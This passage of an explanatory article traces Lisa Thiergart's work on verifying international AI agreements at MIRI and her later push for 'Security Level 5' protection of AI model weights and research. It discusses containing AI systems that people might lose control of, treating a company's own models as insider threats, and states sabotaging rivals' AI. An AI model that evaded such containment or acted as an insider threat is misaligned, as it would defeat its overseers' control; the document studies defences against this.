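| Checking training | Secure processor beside each chip, in a box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it | Under 2 years to design and test |
| Checking evaluations | Proof that the tested and deployed models match | 1–4 years |
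| Checking any rule | Protected whistleblowers and staff interviews | Under 1 year |
| Checking any rule | AI systems that refuse to help break treaties | "1–100? years" |

These rough estimates from 2024 assume that somebody does the work. Most of the methods weren't ready, and the ones closest to use relied more on people than on new hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought that closer physical access could often make up for missing technology. This makes early verification possible in principle, but more dependent on the political trust that verification is supposed to replace.

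Progress in AI could defeat the approach. Better algorithms need fewer chips to reach the same ability, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and a limit on large training runs would miss dangers that arise from later training or use. Scher and Thiergart accepted this, called the size of training runs only a temporary proxy for danger, and thought their methods were unlikely to withstand superintelligent AI. They argued that several imperfect checks could still make cheating much slower and more expensive, and they aimed to make a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. That is a good case for starting early, but it doesn't show that the checks would hold through the decades a long halt might require.

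### Advising governments and mentoring

The team also answered consultations by US agencies. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* lists two sets of comments on guidance connected with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team asked for risks from misaligned systems to be included in a profile of generative AI risks, and suggested specific actions. It also wanted a guide to preventing misuse to stress how uncertain evaluations are, with "less optimistic language". The team responded as well to the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule on reporting the development of advanced models and large computing clusters. MIRI's summaries don't name the individual writers. Stewart had said the team also planned to answer the United Nations, but MIRI lists no submission to it.

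Thiergart was also a technical adviser to the process that produced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's biography of her doesn't describe her advice, so her influence on the text can't be traced.

According to the same biography, she mentored in two successive MATS cohorts. One of her scholars was David Abecassis, formerly lead designer of the strategy game *Teamfight Tactics*. He studied competition between the United States and China under her and then joined the governance team, according to MIRI's team page.

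### Her departure and the team's later work

Thiergart probably left MIRI around March 2025. She still listed MIRI as her affiliation on the December 2024 paper. The biography that mentions "two years" at the institute places them before her work on the SL5 Task Force. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives March 2025 as the task force's founding date, and by 30 May she was speaking publicly as its co-lead. If she left in March, she spent a little under two years at MIRI. But the two jobs may have overlapped, and neither MIRI nor Thiergart seems to have published an exact departure date.

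*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) set out about 400 research questions under four possible futures. Governments could build an off switch and eventually halt frontier AI, the United States could race for control, companies could continue under light regulation, or rival states could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher favoured the halt and thought every other path carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

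The 2024 verification report had mentioned a global pause as one of several ambitious goals and left it for future work. In November 2025 the team made it the centre of a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research, with verification to make up for the lack of trust. They acknowledged that the political will for this didn't yet exist. Thiergart wrote neither work, and they don't show whether she agrees with them. Both are closer to MIRI's 2024 strategy than to her dissent from it, in which she put technical standards and the decisions of AI companies first.

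In December 2025, the team advertised an eight-week research fellowship for 2026, partly to find full-time researchers (*Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, yams, Barnett and colleagues, 2025).

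## Why did she turn to AI security, and what does she argue there?

Thiergart's work at MIRI had already shown that both model evaluations and checks on international agreements depend on security. She doesn't seem to have published a personal account of her move, but the project description on her 2026 Foresight Institute page comes closest. Its stated aims are to keep unsafe models away from hostile states and other malicious groups, and to contain AI systems that people might lose control of, so that researchers have more time to solve alignment. On this view, security serves the same goal as her earlier research.

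### From the task force to Security Level 5

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart and Reiner led at the Institute for Security and Technology from 2025, worked in two tracks. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and government identified obstacles, while engineers and researchers worked in groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The task force had around 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100.

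Thiergart probably founded the organisation Security Level 5 in 2026. Foresight's 2026 page still lists her as a senior director at IST, while her MATS biography, which includes a 2026 fellowship, lists her as chief executive of Security Level 5 and IST as a past role. Neither gives a founding date, and biographies go out of date, so she may have founded it a little earlier. Security Level 5 appears to be the task force under another name, since at least one of its researchers came from the task force and MATS uses both names for the same team. She also had a doctoral affiliation at Oxford, in AI security, during part of this work.

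### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) introduced its security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on what it would take to protect weights from theft. The researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 methods of attack, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and military takeover, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is meant to stop one of those classes and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

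| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
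| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The same country can appear in the last two rows because a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year but gives top priority to only a handful. RAND also asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that adopted every SL5 measure would therefore be following informed advice, but that wouldn't prove it could withstand such an attack.

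### The argument of her 2025 talk

In her May 2025 talk, at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart argued that American AI companies should have the option of SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. She began by citing *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and said that human-level AI was possibly less than two years away and that superintelligence would be relatively likely to follow within a few years. The two years, which she offered only as a possibility, end in May 2027. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Her 2023 estimate of five years to dangerous AI also pointed to 2028, so her timelines had shortened only slightly, if at all.

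She then argued that companies weren't ready. She estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few had perhaps started on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She pointed out that nobody states these levels publicly. As an example of weak defences, she mentioned a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

Published plans give only a partial check on her estimate, because a company can do more than it promises. Sella Nevo led the RAND report and later proposed a government programme to reach SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These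 plans fit her estimate, but outsiders can't confirm it unless companies let them inspect their defences.

The case for protecting weights is stronger, because whoever steals them can train away the model's safeguards and use it for anything. Theft would be attractive because a model like GPT-4 is expensive to train but cheap to run. According to RAND's figures, training it reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Thiergart thought a company's research secrets were even harder to protect, because a few lines of code can be enough to speed up a rival. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

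Theft would matter less if China caught up, especially if it kept publishing its models' weights, but Thiergart argued that sabotage would still be a threat. She expected a "snowball point" when AI systems would do much of the research on their successors and each advance would speed up the next. If two countries were level then, each would have a strong incentive to damage the other's systems, perhaps so subtly that the victim noticed only poor performance. A country set back by months, weeks or even days might lose the lead permanently, though she acknowledged that nobody knows how long a delay it would take.

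This is the most speculative part of her argument, because a permanent loss depends on progress becoming too fast for the victim to recover. The narrower claim that states prepare to disrupt each other's infrastructure has better support. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored attackers are positioning themselves inside critical infrastructure networks for future attacks. The law firm also considers American data centres distinctively attractive targets.

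Thiergart wanted companies to treat their own AI systems as possible insider threats too. She thought strong security could give people time to find better solutions, but it couldn't contain superintelligence indefinitely.

She didn't think companies could simply copy the way governments protect secrets. She thought security clearances take too long, and splitting information among small groups would slow research too much. Engineers wouldn't move to data centres in the desert, and many technical staff aren't US citizens and can't be replaced. As an example, she said that perhaps 70 per cent of the technical staff at Elon Musk's company xAI were East Asian, though she described her staffing numbers as informal assessments from dealing with the companies. Even if the figure was right, it doesn't show how many of them were US citizens, which is what matters for clearances.

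She wanted companies to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones otherwise. Governments could encourage them with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, and intelligence agencies could test the companies' defences.

Her view of compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information they need, is hard to reconcile with the later RAND research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the central principle for protecting research secrets. An isolated network can keep terabytes of weights from leaving, but researchers can still carry ideas out in their memory. If these secrets matter as much as Thiergart said, companies may need much of the compartmentalisation that she thought was too burdensome for them.

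### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 the task force published its first set of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Thiergart wrote this preliminary draft, labelled version 0.1, with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Reiner and a researcher listed only as Guy. They thanked OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but noted that these acknowledgements don't imply endorsement.

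Thiergart and her colleagues have in mind an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access their state has built up over decades. While RAND had considered only the theft of weights, they also want to protect research, software and the data that goes into and comes out of models, and to prevent sabotage. They count misaligned AI systems among the threats, a danger Thiergart had stressed in her talk, but leave measures specific to these systems for a later version.

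Their main example is a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect that by then a model's value will come more from its work inside the company than from paying customers. The design depends on this expectation because they prohibit any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks, so a company couldn't sell online access to a model it kept there.

The document covers networks, buildings, machines, personnel and supply chains. Its section on buildings adapts the American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. Most of the rest is an "overlay" on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each relevant control, the overlay reproduces NIST's text and adds what SL5 requires beyond it. Organisations that already use the catalogue can see what they would have to change.

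This version includes only the measures that take longest to prepare. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly add radio shielding to a finished data centre. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so companies need to ask for them years ahead. Vetting staff and building a programme against insider threats also take time.

Three requirements show how demanding the standard is:

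- **Limits on outgoing data.** Weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single building. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave, so that even an attacker whom nobody notices can't copy the weights in a useful time.
- **Chips that don't trust their computers.** AI chips must be able to stop the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, and must run only approved, cryptographically signed code. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because their memory protection relies on the computer's main processor.
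- **Two vetted people at all times.** Only staff with the highest of five personnel ratings may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

To see how the data limit works, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link out of the enclave carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights would take 20 million seconds, or about 230 days. The same link could carry roughly 17,000 words a second, so if each copy of the model writes 50 words a second, about 330 copies would fill it. A company with thousands of copies doing research would have to keep more of the work inside the enclave or send out less text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They haven't settled on a threshold, and they note that the method fails if the weights aren't much larger than the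 outputs the company needs. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### How soon, and how fast?

The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Companies would prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, then switch to SL5 when they decided they needed it. Estimates of how long the switch would take differ. Her IST biography gives one to three months, IST's page about the task force gives three to six, and the standard gives a maximum of six. Six months is the safest figure to use because it comes from the most detailed document and is the least optimistic.

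These dates fit poorly with the reasons for the project. Thiergart said in her talk that she thought the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years. If human-level AI arrived by May 2027, a 2028 target would be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thought that, on the default path, companies would probably automate AI research before they reached SL5. Six months is also a long time to switch on defences if days or weeks of sabotage could decide the race. Companies would have to start well before the danger was obvious, when they would have the least reason to accept the burden.

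### Cost, productivity and government help

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what their standard would cost. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wanted the government to own them and run them with private partners. He argued that developing the option of SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because companies need not use every tool straight away. This argument works for research and small prototypes, but it is less convincing for buildings and chips, which companies must pay for long before they know whether they will need SL5. Nevo also observed that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't, and having the option alone doesn't solve this problem.

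The effect on productivity is harder to assess because most of it would come after the switch. Thiergart and her colleagues would prohibit interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's activations must first get the code tested and signed. To limit the disruption, they would keep the enclaves small and allow freer experiments elsewhere on the SL5 network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. They also admit that training one model across several sites may become infeasible, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on physical storage devices. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes plans to build a prototype data centre with AI companies and measure how productive researchers are on an isolated network. Until there are results, claims that SL5 would be manageable or ruinous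 are mostly guesses.

The standard doesn't remove the need for government either. Thiergart had called official clearances too slow, and the standard replaces them with private background checks and interviews. But it concedes that private vetting may not be good enough against such capable attackers. It also leaves undecided how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent level, one of the problems that made her want a new system. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

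Somebody would also have to check that companies follow the rules. RAND researchers who studied security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that effective systems need capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. The SL5 Standard mainly supplies the requirements. It lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify a building, and asks whether that gives meaningful assurance.

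It is also uncertain whether anyone can meet the target. The standard tells companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but it calls the best available methods "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and says the full solution needs research breakthroughs. It also leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing in July 2026 about research secrets, likewise expected some of the strongest protections might take years of preparation and government support.

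Thiergart and colleagues reply that the draft is partly meant to expose such problems early, and that waiting would remove the option. In her talk, Thiergart also argued that the work is worth continuing even if companies fall short of SL5, because they can still make attacks much more expensive. That argument is easier to defend than the promise of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, since RAND found worthwhile improvements at every level below SL5.
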